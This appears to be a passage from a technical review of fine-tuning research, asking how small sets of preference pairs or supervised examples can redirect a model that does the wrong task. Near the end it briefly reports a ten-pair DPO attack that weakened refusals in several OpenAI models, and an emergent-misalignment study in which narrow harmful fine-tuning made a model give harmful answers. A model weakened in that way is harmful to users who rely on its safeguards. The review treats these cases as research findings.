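Random choice would give a failure rate of 25% on the science questions, which have four options, and 50% on the film reviews and financial news, which have two labels. The two smallest models failed far more often than this, so they were still doing the ordinary task rather than responding to the unusual instruction at random.

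The 9-billion-parameter model failed more often than the 4-billion one on both sentiment sets. On financial news, its failure rate averaged 57.3% across the three wordings, with a standard deviation of 47 points. With a spread that large, it must have failed on fewer than 10% of items with one wording and on more than 80% with another. An evaluator who tried only one wording could have concluded either that the model followed the instruction or that it ignored it.

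Tasks with two labels give another reason to count only the items a model can solve. If a model misclassifies an item and then reverses its label as instructed, it gives the true label and is wrongly counted as failing. On a set of social-media comments, the largest model gave the true label 10.0% of the time when told to give the opposite one. However, it had misclassified about a tenth of the comments, and among those it had classified correctly, it failed on only 2.7%.

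The study does not show that fine-tuning caused the preference for the usual answer. Farajidizaji and Raina tested only instruction-tuned models, not their untuned versions, so the preference could date from pretraining. They also switched off the models' reasoning mode, and a model that can work through the instruction before answering may do better. A request for a wrong answer also conflicts with any training to be accurate, unlike a request to rewrite a question.

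### Telling one instruction from another

The editing assistant faces a slightly different problem, because the text it must edit is itself a request. Moon, Seo and colleagues (2024), in *Find the Intention of Instruction*, noticed that models told to paraphrase "Write a creative poem about a turtle" often wrote the poem. They built a benchmark called IoInst (parts of the paper call it IntInst) to measure this. Each of its 631 items contains a finished text and four instructions, only one of which could have produced that text. The model has to identify that instruction without carrying out any of the four.

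Two scores distinguish doing the wrong task from doing the right task badly. The selection rate is the share of outputs that repeat any of the four instructions. The second score is the share of those selections that are correct. In the easier version of the test, the three wrong instructions are unrelated to the text. In the harder version, all four instructions share the same main request, but the wrong ones add a detail that the text contradicts, such as a word limit it exceeds.

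| Model | Selection rate, unrelated instructions | Correct among selections | Selection rate, differing details | Correct among selections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 53.3% | 89.4% | 31.1% | 36.3% |
| Gemma-7B | 70.7% | 74.2% | 72.6% | 70.9% |
| Llama-3-8B | 81.7% | 92.6% | 73.3% | 32.2% |
| GPT-4o | 95.8% | 99.5% | 97.9% | 49.8% |

Mistral-7B made no selection on nearly half of the easier items, but when it did select an instruction, it was right nine times out of ten. This shows that it could do the task but often did something else. On the harder items, GPT-4o nearly always attempted the selection but was right only half the time, compared with 25% for guessing. More examples of selecting would do little for GPT-4o here, because it needs training in checking details.

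The selection rate somewhat overstates the wrong-task problem. Moon and colleagues counted a selection only if the output overlapped almost completely with one of the instructions, so refusals and suggested alternatives count as failures, and a correct choice followed by a long explanation might too. Mistral-7B made no selection on 46.7% of the easier items, so it carried out an embedded instruction on at most that share of them. GPT-4o's scores on the easier items may also be slightly too high, because Moon and colleagues used its mistakes to find ambiguous items and then replaced the instructions that caused the ambiguity.

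Some embedded instructions were much more distracting than others. Outputs failed the selection test 93.6% of the time when one option was a request to find the main clause of a supplied sentence, but never when one was "Name three ways to extend the battery life of a laptop". Moon and colleagues found that instructions with several lines and complex requirements caused the most trouble, although longer instructions are also harder to copy exactly. If length does matter, a developer who tests the editing assistant only on one-line questions like the basil one will underestimate the fault, because users also paste in whole emails with three questions and a list of conditions.

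The selection rate also depended on the wording of the outer instruction. Averaged over all models and versions of the test, it was 80.3% with the best wording and 53.8% with the worst. Adding worked examples to the prompt lowered the rate, possibly because the examples contained more instructions. All the models date from 2024 or earlier, and Moon and colleagues, like Farajidizaji and Raina, tested them only after instruction tuning.

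### The output format comes first

An older paper, *Two-stage LLM Fine-tuning with Less Specialization and More Generalization* (2022), does compare a model before and after fine-tuning. Wang, Si and colleagues fine-tuned mT5 XXL, a multilingual model with 13 billion parameters and no instruction tuning, on a single dataset in which the model reads two sentences and outputs "True" if the first implies the second and "False" if not. As training went on, they also tested it on trivia questions, each preceded by a worked example showing the kind of answer wanted.

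Wang and colleagues fine-tuned a language model on a task whose outputs were "True" or "False". After 300 training steps, the model gave one of these answers to 90% of trivia questions. After 500 steps, it did the same for more than 99% of requests to translate English into German. It also responded "True" when given a report of a Lewis Hamilton victory to summarise. Wang and colleagues call this format specialisation, meaning that the model reproduces the form of its training outputs whatever the input is.

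After the model was fine-tuned on one inference dataset, its accuracy on trivia fell from 17.6% to 0.15%, and its scores for translation and summarisation fell to zero. General damage to the model can't explain these drops, because its accuracy on another inference dataset with the same output format rose from 46.4% to 73.2%. The model applied what it had learned about inference to the new dataset, but it also used the inference output format for every other task.

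Wang and colleagues then tested what the model learns first. They made a copy of the dataset with the labels shuffled, so that the model could learn only that every output is one of two words. They compared the parameter updates from the shuffled and the real data using cosine similarity, which is 1 when two updates point the same way and 0 when they are unrelated. The similarity was close to 1 at the first step and had dropped to about 0.2 by step 400. This suggests that the model learned almost nothing but the format early in training and learned to judge the sentences later. Stopping sooner would therefore be a poor remedy, since the model would have learned little besides the format.

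The same paper proposes a remedy, ProMoT (prompt tuning with model tuning), which aims to store the format in a part that can be removed. The first stage freezes the model and trains a soft prompt, a short series of trainable vectors placed before the input. The soft prompt should absorb mostly format, because format is learned first and a soft prompt has little capacity. The second stage freezes the soft prompt and trains the model with it still attached. The soft prompt is then removed for any task with a different format.

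A model trained with ProMoT scored 92.8% on the original inference task, against 92.1% for ordinary fine-tuning, and kept its 17.6% accuracy on trivia. Its summaries scored slightly higher than the untuned model's. The order of the stages was essential, since trivia accuracy was 0.75% when Wang and colleagues trained the soft prompt and the model together, and 0.83% when they used a fixed random prompt. Training on English-to-French translation gave a similar result. With four worked examples in the prompt, the English-to-German score fell from 8.8 to 0.2 after ordinary fine-tuning but rose to 15.6 with ProMoT.

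So a model can learn the new task without losing its other behaviour, at least in this extreme setting. Training data with only two permitted outputs is about as uniform as it can be, and mT5 was already weak at trivia. Rewritten sentences vary much more, so an editing dataset should push the model less strongly towards a single form of output. But rewritten sentences do share a formal style, and the model will probably learn that style well before it learns anything about when to rewrite.

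ProMoT's success also leaves open whether the ordinary fine-tuned model had lost the ability to answer trivia questions or still had it, hidden by the new format. The model no longer answered these questions, but that would happen in either case.

### Training data with a built-in shortcut

Wang and colleagues used only SFT. In *Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models*, Shuieh, Singhal and colleagues at Scale AI (2025) compared SFT with DPO and KTO (Kahneman–Tversky Optimisation), which learns from single responses marked good or bad rather than from pairs of responses. They planted misleading patterns in the training sets, then tested the models on a wider range of material.

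The training data contained two kinds of planted pattern. In feature ambiguity, the chosen responses share an irrelevant feature that the rejected ones lack. If nearly every correct answer about a passage includes a date, the data don't show whether the task is to answer correctly or to mention a date. In distributional narrowness, the training set covers only a small part of the real task. For example, every arithmetic problem might have an answer between 1 and 5. The 2,000 statements in the previous section are also narrow, because they include no questions. Preference pairs for the same assistant could easily have feature ambiguity. If every chosen rewrite ends in a question mark and every rejected answer in a full stop, a model could fit the pairs by still giving gardening advice and adding a question at the end.

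Shuieh and colleagues trained Llama chat models with 3, 8 and 70 billion parameters on nine datasets. The pattern affected 10% of the examples in one version of each dataset and 90% in the other. They used three training methods, which produced 162 trained models in total. The table shows percentage accuracy for the 10% version and then the 90% version, averaged over the three model sizes.

| Task and planted pattern | SFT | DPO | KTO |
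|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic, answers limited to 1–5 | 53.8 → 64.3 | 78.7 → 77.9 | 80.0 → 75.1 |
| Arithmetic, certain common words in correct solutions | 55.1 → 56.7 | 77.5 → 78.1 | 80.2 → 80.7 |
| Questions on a passage, a date in correct answers | 39.9 → 42.3 | 31.1 → 30.2 | 30.4 → 31.7 |
| Questions on a passage, "no answer" as the chosen response | 46.5 → 10.8 | 30.9 → 28.4 | 30.7 → 20.0 |
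| Writing under constraints, tiny vocabulary | 38.5 → 32.9 | 40.1 → 37.1 | 38.4 → 39.9 |

DPO and KTO did better on arithmetic at both levels. SFT did better on questions about a passage, except when 90% of the examples taught the model to respond "no answer". In that case, SFT's accuracy fell to 10.8%, while DPO's stayed at 28.4%. This result is the closest in the study to wrong-task behaviour, since the SFT models had presumably learned to decline questions they could otherwise have answered. Shuieh and colleagues report only accuracy, so how often the models declined is unknown. Nearly every model scored close to zero on two further writing tests, regardless of method.

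Shuieh and colleagues conclude that preference methods can be relatively robust in arithmetic and that the best method depends on the task. But their results may also reflect DPO barely changing the models. The researchers ran SFT for three passes through the data at a learning rate of 0.00002, and DPO for one pass at 0.000003. The product of passes and learning rate, a crude measure of how far training can move a model, is twenty times larger for SFT. The batch size was 512, so even a set of 5,000 pairs would have given DPO only about ten updates. Across the four patterns planted in the passage questions, seven of DPO's eight average scores lie between 30.1% and 31.1%. A model that had learned almost nothing from the pairs would produce similar results. Shuieh and colleagues do not report scores from before training, which would show whether DPO had changed the models.

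The arithmetic results support the same conclusion. SFT was 22–25 points behind DPO when the shortcut affected only 10% of the examples, and SFT did slightly better with more contamination. The shortcut is therefore unlikely to be the main reason for the gap. SFT may have made the models worse at arithmetic, perhaps because of the higher learning rate. *SFT Doesn’t Always Hurt General Capabilities* (2026) found that a smaller learning rate greatly reduced the damage SFT did to a model's other skills, with comparable results on the task it was trained for.

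For the editing assistant, the "no answer" result shows a risk of SFT on narrow data, but it is not good evidence that preference pairs are safe from shortcuts. A preference-training run strong enough to make a model rewrite text instead of answering it could also teach the model whatever else distinguishes the chosen responses from the rejected ones.

### Suppressed abilities and lost ones

SFT can lower a model's mathematics scores even when the training data is unrelated to mathematics. *Why does off-model SFT degrade capabilities* (2026) describes experiments that trained a student model on answers written by a different model, the teacher. The prompts came from Alpaca, a general chat dataset, and the researchers trained mainly with LoRA. They tested each student on 200 problems from each of four benchmarks.

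Most students kept their scores on multiple-choice knowledge questions and on simple checkable instructions. Several did much worse on competition mathematics, with the largest losses on the hardest problems. Removing the few mathematics problems from the chat data made no difference. The decline differs from the basil fault because the students still attempted the problems they were given. The study is useful here for how the researchers worked out what had happened to the missing ability.

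Students from the Qwen family also got worse after training on answers from Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, both stronger models, which suggests that the harm did not come from copying a weaker model's mistakes. Training on the teacher's lists of three-digit numbers did much less harm than training on its chat answers, although the lists were even less predictable to the students. This is evidence against the explanation that unfamiliar text does harm by changing a model's parameters erratically.

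A third possibility was that training had damaged the parameters in some general way. To test this, the researchers trained students on an equal mix of two kinds of example. In one, the system prompt contained "mode A" and the answers were the student's own. In the other, it contained "mode B" and the answers were the teacher's. General damage would have lowered mathematics scores in both modes, but they fell only when the test prompt contained "mode B". The trained parameters could therefore still produce the original performance.

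The researchers could usually restore most of a student's mathematics score with a small amount of SFT. They trained the student on answers it had given to general chat prompts before its training on the teacher.

Ordinary chat answers contain nothing that could teach a model to solve olympiad problems, so the ability must still have been there, and the training must have changed only whether the model used it. If the first round of SFT had erased the ability, the model would have needed many worked problems to get it back. The speed of the recovery alone would not show that the ability had survived, because a model might relearn an easy skill quickly. A stricter test would also give the same chat answers to a model that had never been good at mathematics, to confirm that its score stays low.

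A developer could apply this test to the editing assistant if the model rewrote questions before SFT but not after. They would collect the original model's answers to unrelated prompts, such as requests for recipes, and briefly train the tuned model on them. If the tuned model began to rewrite questions again, it could not have learned how from those answers, so the ability must have survived SFT. The same training might also undo the formal tone the developer wanted, so the test is better for diagnosing the problem than for fixing it.

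The researchers suggest that the students scored lower because they had picked up the teacher's style of reasoning but were bad at using it. Other work fits this explanation. *How to Fine-Tune a Reasoning Model* (Huang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) also attributes lower scores to a difference in style between the training data and the model. SFT on a teacher's answers lowered a reasoning model's score on a programming benchmark by 3.25%, while data that the teacher and the student wrote together raised it by 11.25%. *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities* credits on-policy training, which carried over to other subjects better than off-policy training with both SFT and reinforcement learning.

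Training data may not need to be strictly on-policy. *Why does off-model SFT degrade capabilities* also had models write answers in pirate speech, then trained the same models on those answers without the pirate instruction. The answers were off-policy, but training on them did little harm to the models' mathematical ability. If that holds more widely, a developer who needs rewrites that the assistant seldom produces could prompt the assistant more strongly to write them, instead of taking them from another model.

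Recovery was less complete when the researchers updated all of the model's weights instead of using LoRA. The Qwen students' scores still fell in only one mode and recovered fully. Llama-70B, trained on the answers of its smaller relative Llama-8B, got worse in both modes and recovered only partly. The researchers suspect that it had trouble telling the two models' answers apart, but they note that this doesn't explain why the problem appeared only with full fine-tuning. They also tried to restore performance with reinforcement learning, which did not work consistently. A developer who has fine-tuned all of an assistant's weights should therefore check that it can still rewrite questions before relying on a few hundred preference pairs to restore the behaviour.

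## Experiments that redirect a model with few preference pairs

A direct test of whether preference pairs can correct a model would involve fine-tuning it until it does the wrong task, training it on a small set of pairs, and counting how often it then does the right task. Most published experiments skip the first step and start from a general chat model with an unwanted behaviour, then compare several ways of training it to change that behaviour.

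### Asking instead of guessing

In *Learning to Clarify*, researchers at Google trained a model to choose between answering a question and asking what the user meant. In one example, a table gives a company's liabilities for 2018 and 2019, and the user asks for the total without naming a year. A model trained with SFT on 50 conversations answered $909, the 2019 figure. A model trained on the same conversations with the researchers' method asked which year the user meant, was told 2018, and correctly answered $1,305.

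The first model read the table correctly, but it should have asked for clarification instead of answering. The editing assistant makes a similar mistake when it answers the basil question, but its task is simpler because it should never answer questions. The first model has to answer clear questions and ask about unclear ones.

The researchers call their method ACT (action-based contrastive self-training). An action here is either asking a clarifying question or answering. In the first phase, each assistant turn in the training conversations becomes the chosen response of a pair. Gemini Ultra, a large Google model, then writes the rejected response, with instructions to take the opposite action. Every pair therefore contrasts two actions, as the basil pair contrasts a rewrite with an answer.

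The second phase is DPO with the continual sampling described earlier, and Gemini is both the classifier and the simulated user. If the model takes the wrong action, its response replaces the rejected response that Gemini wrote, so training makes a mistake the model has just made less likely. If the action is right, the whole exchange replaces the chosen response when the final answer is correct and the rejected response when it is not.

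A developer could use a simpler version for the editing assistant, without a simulated user, because a rewrite completes the task in one turn. The software would need a classifier to tell rewrites from answers and some way to check the quality of the rewrites.

The researchers trained on 50, 100 or 250 conversations. One conversation can supply several pairs, and the 250 conversations in the financial dataset produced 1,923 training examples. At the same rate, 50 conversations would give about 385. Training ran for up to 12 passes over the data, and a prompt could be paired with a different rejected response on each pass. The largest run took about 16 hours on eight high-end GPUs.

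### Results on financial questions

The liabilities question comes from PACIFIC, a set of conversations about financial tables and text. The researchers used it to compare ACT with SFT on the original responses and with an ordinary form of DPO. For the DPO baseline, two Gemini models each wrote a response, and the larger model's response was used as the chosen one. The two responses could therefore take the same action.

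The table gives accuracy and macro F1. Accuracy is the percentage of turns on which the model took the right action. Macro F1 is the average of the F1 scores for asking and answering, so the rarer action counts as much as the common one. The F1 score for asking combines the share of the model's questions that were necessary with the share of necessary questions that it asked. The score for answering works the same way.

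| Conversations | SFT accuracy | DPO accuracy | ACT accuracy | SFT macro F1 | DPO macro F1 | ACT macro F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 86.7 | 84.3 | 91.8 | 69.0 | 59.4 | 82.2 |
| 100 | 90.6 | 85.6 | 92.2 | 82.3 | 61.3 | 86.0 |
| 250 | 93.1 | 93.5 | 94.8 | 86.9 | 87.7 | 89.6 |

The accuracy figures understate the differences between the methods because, judging from the published scores, about 84% of turns called for an answer rather than a question. A model that never asked a question would therefore be about 84% accurate, and ordinary DPO trained on 50 conversations was no more accurate than that.

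The same scores allow a rough estimate of how often each model asked a question when it should have. With 50 conversations, DPO asked in about a fifth of these cases, SFT in about a third and ACT in a little over half. With 250 conversations, all three asked in about three-quarters of them, and ACT still scored slightly higher because it asked fewer unnecessary questions.

DPO's poor start may come partly from Gemini Ultra, which wrote its chosen responses. With ten example conversations in its prompt, Gemini Ultra had an accuracy of 84.5% and a macro F1 of only 49.4, so it hardly ever asked clarifying questions. It is harder to explain how DPO reached 93.5% with 250 conversations, well above Gemini Ultra.

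All three methods started from Zephyr 7B-β, an open model whose developers had already trained it with DPO on UltraFeedback. The 50 conversations were therefore a small addition to a large amount of earlier preference training. The researchers decided when to stop preference training by measuring the margin on pairs from each task's original validation set. They report the PACIFIC results on that dataset's public validation set, so if the two overlap, the scores for DPO and ACT may be slightly too high. They give no error estimates, and differences of one or two points at 250 conversations could be noise.

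Prompting a larger model worked about as well as the smallest ACT run. Gemini 1.5 Pro, with ten example conversations in its prompt, took the right action on 91.9% of turns. ACT's advantage is that a 7-billion-parameter model can match this without examples in its prompt.

### Which parts of the method mattered

The researchers also removed parts of ACT and retrained the model on the 50 PACIFIC conversations. The last column below shows how much the model's answers overlapped with the correct answer after it had asked a clarifying question.

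| Training method | Macro F1 for the action | Answers after a question |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | 69.0 | 43.5 |
| DPO on pairs from two Gemini models | 59.4 | 35.6 |
| ACT with the actions in each pair picked at random | 63.2 | 32.8 |
| DPO on fixed pairs with opposite actions | 74.8 | 40.5 |
| The same, plus responses sampled from the model | 81.4 | 50.1 |
| Full ACT, with simulated users | 82.2 | 57.2 |

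DPO did worse than SFT when its pairs had no consistent contrast between actions and better when they did. The DPO loss was the same in both cases. The contrast wasn't the only difference, though, because the chosen responses in the fixed pairs came from the original conversations instead of from Gemini. Picking the actions at random is also a harsh control, since it often marks the wrong action as chosen. Still, both comparisons suggest that the contrast between actions matters a great deal.

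Sampling from the model added another 6.6 points. The researchers suggest that Gemini's rejected responses may be unlike anything the model would write, which fits the squeezing argument for training on a model's own mistakes. Simulating the user hardly changed which action the model chose, but it improved the answers that followed a question. For a one-turn editing task, most of the benefit should therefore come from the contrast and the sampling.

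ACT also worked on models that had not been through DPO. On Mistral 7B, the model Zephyr was made from, SFT reached a macro F1 of 57.7 and ACT reached 75.7. This 18-point gain is larger than Zephyr's 13, although Zephyr's final score was higher. On Gemma 2B, a smaller Google model, the gain was only 5 points. Earlier preference training seems helpful but not necessary.

The conference version of *Learning to Clarify* adds a test that uses action labels from Gemini 1.5 Pro in place of human ones. The two sets of labels agreed 98.5% of the time. With 50 conversations, training on Gemini's labels gave a macro F1 of 80.1, compared with 82.2 for human labels. Telling a rewrite from an answer is probably at least as easy as labelling these actions, so a developer could use a model to sort the editing assistant's outputs and check a sample by hand.

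### Two further tasks

The researchers built a second dataset, AmbigSQL, from requests for information in a database. Gemini wrote a vague version of each clear request, for example by leaving out which details the user wanted. The model had to answer clear requests with an SQL database query and vague ones with a clarifying question. Half of the requests were vague, so a model that never asked a question would choose the right type of reply 50% of the time.

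The table gives the percentage of right actions, followed by the percentage of conversations that ended with a query returning the correct result.

| Conversations | SFT | Ordinary DPO | ACT |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 77.4 / 21.9 | 72.1 / 35.9 | 80.8 / 43.6 |
| 100 | 97.2 / 43.3 | 97.0 / 45.3 | 99.2 / 48.0 |
| 250 | 99.8 / 51.0 | 99.9 / 47.0 | 99.9 / 52.3 |

After training on 100 conversations, models chose the right action almost every time, whichever method was used. Learning to write correct queries took much more data. SFT on all 14,000 conversations raised correct results to 63.1%, while accuracy on the action stayed at 99.8%. These results help measure how redirecting a model differs from teaching it a skill. However, the choice may have been unusually easy here, because one model wrote all the vague requests and its wording could have given them away.

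The conference version also compared ACT with IRPO (iterative reasoning preference optimisation), another form of DPO that samples from the model. With 50 AmbigSQL conversations, IRPO took the right action 91.0% of the time, about ten percentage points more than ACT, but only 27.8% of its conversations ended with a correct result.

In the third dataset, Abg-CoQA, users ask questions about a passage, and only a few of the questions are ambiguous. With 250 training conversations, ordinary DPO had the highest accuracy of the three training methods, at 88.0%, but its macro F1 was 46.8. DPO had probably taught the model never to ask for clarification, because a model that answered every question would get exactly these two scores if 88% of the questions were clear.

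ACT's macro F1 was 51–53 at all three data sizes, only a little better. Its final answers were closer to the correct ones than the other methods' answers were, but it had barely learned when to ask. The comparison with SFT at 250 conversations is also uncertain, because SFT's macro F1 is 45.1 in the preprint but 53.5 in the conference version, just above ACT's 53.3.

ACT therefore gives good evidence of redirection on PACIFIC and AmbigSQL but weak evidence on Abg-CoQA. Abg-CoQA also shows how an editing test could mislead. If 88% of the test inputs are statements, an assistant that rewrites every statement but answers the questions instead of rewriting them will score 88%, so the evaluator needs to score questions separately.

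### Comparisons from seven demonstrations

ACT starts with whole conversations and uses a large model to write the first rejected responses. *Aligning Language Models with Demonstrated Feedback* (Shaikh, Lam and colleagues, 2024) introduces DITTO (demonstration iterated task optimisation), a method designed to work without either. It needs only a handful of examples of what one person wants.

DITTO starts with a short round of SFT on the demonstrations. It then samples several responses from the model for each prompt and treats all of them as worse than the demonstration, which gives preference pairs without further labelling. After some DPO training, it samples again from the updated model and repeats the process. In each batch, 70% of the pairs compare a demonstration with the current model's responses, and 20% compare it with those of an earlier version. The remaining 10% compare responses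 from a later version and an earlier one, preferring the later version's on the assumption that the model is getting better.

With ten samples per demonstration, seven demonstrations produce 70 rejected responses per round, or 280 over four rounds. The model therefore trains on hundreds of comparisons even though a person writes only seven texts.

Shaikh and colleagues used DITTO to make Mistral 7B write like a particular author. They trained on seven texts by each of 20 authors, half of them journalists and half writers of emails and blog posts. GPT-4 then judged which of two outputs sounded more like a real text by the same author. The win rates below are averages over comparisons with all the other methods.

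| Method | Emails and blog posts | News articles |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral, seven examples in the prompt | 46.9% | 40.4% |
| GPT-4, seven examples in the prompt | 63.9% | 53.7% |
| SFT on the seven texts | 56.8% | 73.9% |
| DITTO | 71.7% | 82.5% |

DITTO's lead over GPT-4 on emails and blog posts was not statistically significant, but its other leads were. GPT-4 may also rate text like its own more highly, so Shaikh and colleagues ran a blind test with 16 people. Each participant wrote or edited four sample emails and later chose between outputs for new email tasks. DITTO won 68.8% of its comparisons, SFT won 55.5%, and GPT-4, using a prompt the participant had written, won 46.9%.

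Fresh samples helped here too. In a separate comparison on the emails and blog posts, DITTO's win rate fell from 70.1% to 57.3% when all the rejected responses came from the start of training, and to 45.8% when the researchers replaced the reference model with the latest version of the model after each round. A fixed reference probably stops a model from drifting too far when it has only seven texts to learn from. Performance also got worse after about six rounds.

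These experiments changed the style of a model that was already writing emails before training, so they are only indirect evidence about wrong-task behaviour. Shaikh and colleagues also suspect that a handful of demonstrations can't teach both instruction-following and a personal style at once, so the model needs to follow instructions beforehand.

Shaikh and colleagues found that demonstrations were about ten times as efficient as asking the same people to choose between pairs of outputs. This supports rewriting a few responses by hand when an assistant answers 98% of questions, since two sampled responses would usually both be answers.

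DITTO assumes that every response from the model is worse than the demonstration, which could cause trouble later in training. Once the model has begun to rewrite questions, DITTO would reject its good rewrites along with its answers. The pairs with good rewrites would then contain two very similar texts, and training on such pairs tends to make chosen responses less likely. ACT avoids much of this problem by classifying each sampled response before deciding whether to use it as the chosen or rejected one.

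### Translation into the wrong language

Wrong-task behaviour is easy to identify in translation because software can check for it. A model told to translate into German may produce fluent French or English instead. Researchers call this off-target translation, and it often happens with language pairs that were missing from the fine-tuning data.

More varied instructions do not reliably prevent translation into the wrong language. *Towards Boosting Many-to-Many Multilingual Machine Translation with Large Language Models* (2024) attributes much of the poor translation between such languages to this off-target output, which it describes as a failure to follow the instruction. When the researchers varied the wording of the instructions during fine-tuning, translation improved slightly for models with 7 billion parameters and not at all for those with 13 billion. Presumably, nothing in the training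 data penalised output in the wrong language.

*Building Accurate Translation-Tailored LLMs with Language Aware Instruction Tuning* (2024) adds such a penalty. After ordinary fine-tuning, the researchers took correct translations and changed the language named in the instruction, so that a good French translation now followed a request for German. They then trained the model to make these mismatched outputs less likely, using an unlikelihood loss. For a token with probability $\pi$, this loss is

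$$L_{\text{UL}} = -\log(1 - \pi)$$

The loss is 2.30 when the unwanted token has a probability of 0.9 and 0.11 when it has a probability of 0.1. Across 16 translation directions missing from the training data, the method reduced off-target output and improved the translations. The researchers mix this loss with the usual SFT loss and warn that the model may overfit to it if it is weighted too heavily.

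This method uses no pairs and no reference model, so it is not preference optimisation. But the mismatched examples contain the same kind of information as the rejected response in the basil pair, because the French text and the gardening advice are both good responses to a different instruction. The unlikelihood loss may also have an advantage over DPO, because its push on a token's score is proportional to the token's probability. The push therefore fades once the token becomes unlikely, which should limit the squeezing effect.

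An earlier study, *Unlikelihood Tuning on Negative Samples Amazingly Improves Zero-Shot Translation* (2023), used similar negative examples with dedicated translation models. It also suggests that the models could follow the language instruction. Their internal representations for untrained translation directions resembled those for trained ones when the researchers supplied the correct translation up to a given word, but became disordered when the researchers supplied text in the wrong language. A few wrong words at the start may therefore be enough to make the whole translation go wrong.

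A developer could make mismatched examples for the editing assistant with little work. If the company already has customers' gardening questions with good answers, it can put the editing instruction in front of each question and mark the old answer as rejected. These answers would be off-policy, so the developer should check that they resemble what the assistant writes. The translation studies also don't establish how few examples would be enough, because they concern the value of the contrast.

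### Pairs that changed little

Small sets of pairs can also have almost no effect. In *An Empirical Study of SFT-DPO Interaction and Parameterization in Small Language Models*, Feng and Yang (2026) trained GPT-2, an old model with only 124 million parameters, to continue Shakespeare's sonnets. After SFT on the sonnets, they ran DPO with Shakespeare's lines as the chosen response and the model's continuation as the rejected one. They scored the results with chrF, which measures the overlap in short character sequences between the output and the original text.

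| Preference pairs | Source of the prompts | Change in chrF after DPO |
|---|---|---|
| 97 | Sonnets already used for SFT | +0.19 |
| 65 | Sonnets not used for SFT | +0.28 |
| 325 | The same 65 sonnets, with up to five rejected continuations each | 0 |

The scores were around 42 out of 100, with a standard deviation of about 0.28 across random seeds. The third set was the largest but did not improve them. Feng and Yang think the model saw the same few prompts too often.

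This is weak evidence against using pairs to correct wrong-task behaviour, because both responses in every pair attempt the same task. The researchers also kept only continuations that overlapped substantially with the original, so the two responses in each pair were fairly similar. GPT-2 could not write a good sonnet, and training it to prefer Shakespeare to its own attempts would not give it that ability. The DPO loss printed in the paper also leaves out the reference model, which makes the results harder to compare with others.

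Feng and Yang's second task suggests that the small number of pairs was not the only problem. They trained GPT-2 on 283,011 labelled examples to decide whether two questions meant the same thing. SFT alone reached 89.87% accuracy. Adding DPO, with the correct label as chosen and the wrong label as rejected, raised it to 90.05%. We would expect such a small gain from the earlier two-response example, since this task has only two possible labels.

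Another failure appears only in forum comments from 2026, which deserve less weight than a paper. One commenter tried to teach Qwen3-30B, an open model, to talk like a pirate. A much smaller model wrote both the chosen responses, in pirate speech, and the rejected ones, in ordinary English. After DPO, Qwen3-30B still didn't generally talk like a pirate. The commenter tried longer training, a higher learning rate and a variant of DPO, but lowering β worked best. The model then sometimes used pirate speech, but its output got worse on both ordinary chat prompts and mathematics.

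A second commenter saw the same failure and then added a line to every prompt telling the model to play a fictional character. With this line in both training and testing, a larger model, Qwen3-235B, talked like a pirate on about 60% of new prompts. This fits the argument that a behaviour needs a reasonable starting probability, since a model playing a character is more likely to sound like a pirate. But the model's size may explain part of the result. Neither commenter says how many pairs they used.

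A low β does not always cause damage. On PACIFIC, the ACT researchers got their best results with β = 0.01, a tenth of the common default, and the model's answers improved. They also used a very low learning rate of 0.0000005, and many of their rejected responses came from the model itself. With β = 0.01, the 441-fold shift in the earlier worked example would lower the loss only from 0.693 to 0.663.

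The number of pairs also does not predict the size of the effect. The 325 sonnet pairs had no effect, but Yoon, Jeung and colleagues weakened refusals in several OpenAI models with ten pairs (*Few-Shot Truly Benign DPO Attack for Jailbreaking LLMs*). Developers should therefore test for unintended changes in behaviour even when they train on a very small set.

### Small supervised sets

SFT can also redirect a model with little data. In one case, researchers restored lost mathematics scores by training models on their own earlier chat answers. *Emergent Misalignment & Realignment* (Tennant, Timm and colleagues) reports a similar recovery from a more serious fault, emergent misalignment, in which SFT on a narrow set of harmful examples makes a model give harmful answers to unrelated questions.

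In one experiment, researchers fine-tuned a Llama model with 8 billion parameters on 2,752 medical questions with dangerous answers. The model began to describe humans as flawed and temporary, and it attributed *Romeo and Juliet* to Mickey Mouse. To try to repair it, the researchers ran four passes of supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on 1,600 question-and-answer pairs drawn from six optimistic essays about AI. They report that this kind of training returned models to their original level of alignment.

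Unlike the ACT and DITTO experiments, this one created the fault before trying to correct it. Several of the test questions asked about AI, humans or the model's own plans, and the repair data trained the model to write hopefully about those subjects, so some of the recovery may have come from learning what to say on a familiar topic. A stronger test would check whether the model had also stopped giving dangerous medical advice, since the repair data probably taught it little about medicine. Tennant and colleagues did the work as a short course project and did not compare SFT with preference training.

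The ACT results suggest that pairs have the greatest advantage over SFT when there is very little data. On PACIFIC, ACT's lead over SFT in accuracy was 5.1 points with 50 conversations and 1.7 points with 250. On AmbigSQL, the lead fell from 3.4 points to 0.1. The comparison somewhat favours ACT, which also used Gemini to write responses, classify actions and play the user. A developer with a few hundred good rewrites of questions should therefore try SFT on them first. Pairs are more likely to be worth the extra work when rewrites are scarce or when the assistant still answers questions after SFT instead of rewriting them.

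## Which preference pairs work

The number of pairs does not predict their effect, so researchers also study what the pairs contain, varying the pairs while keeping the training method fixed. These studies have mostly used thousands of general chat pairs and measured overall quality, so their explanations may apply to an editing fault better than their numbers do. Several report win rates on AlpacaEval, a benchmark in which a judge model compares a model's responses with those of a version of GPT-4. The win rates below include AlpacaEval's length correction, because judges tend to favour longer responses.

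### The chosen response

Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, started with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model that had been through SFT only. For each of 41,633 UltraFeedback prompts, they ranked five responses by reward model score. They ran DPO on different combinations of these responses. The table also gives scores on IFEval, which tests whether a model follows instructions that a program can check, such as a word limit.

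| Chosen response | Rejected response | AlpacaEval | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| (before DPO) | | 12.7 | 74.3 |
| Best | Worst | 36.5 | 77.4 |
| Best | Low | 34.5 | 76.9 |
| Best | Medium | 34.2 | 76.7 |
| Best | High | 33.6 | 76.0 |
| High | Worst | 30.9 | 77.0 |
| Medium | Worst | 26.7 | 75.8 |
| Low | Worst | 25.8 | 76.5 |

Changing the rejected response moved the win rate by about 3 points, and changing the chosen one moved it by almost 11. In a further test, Pan and colleagues kept the chosen responses and picked worse rejected ones, which added only 0.8 to 1.4 points.

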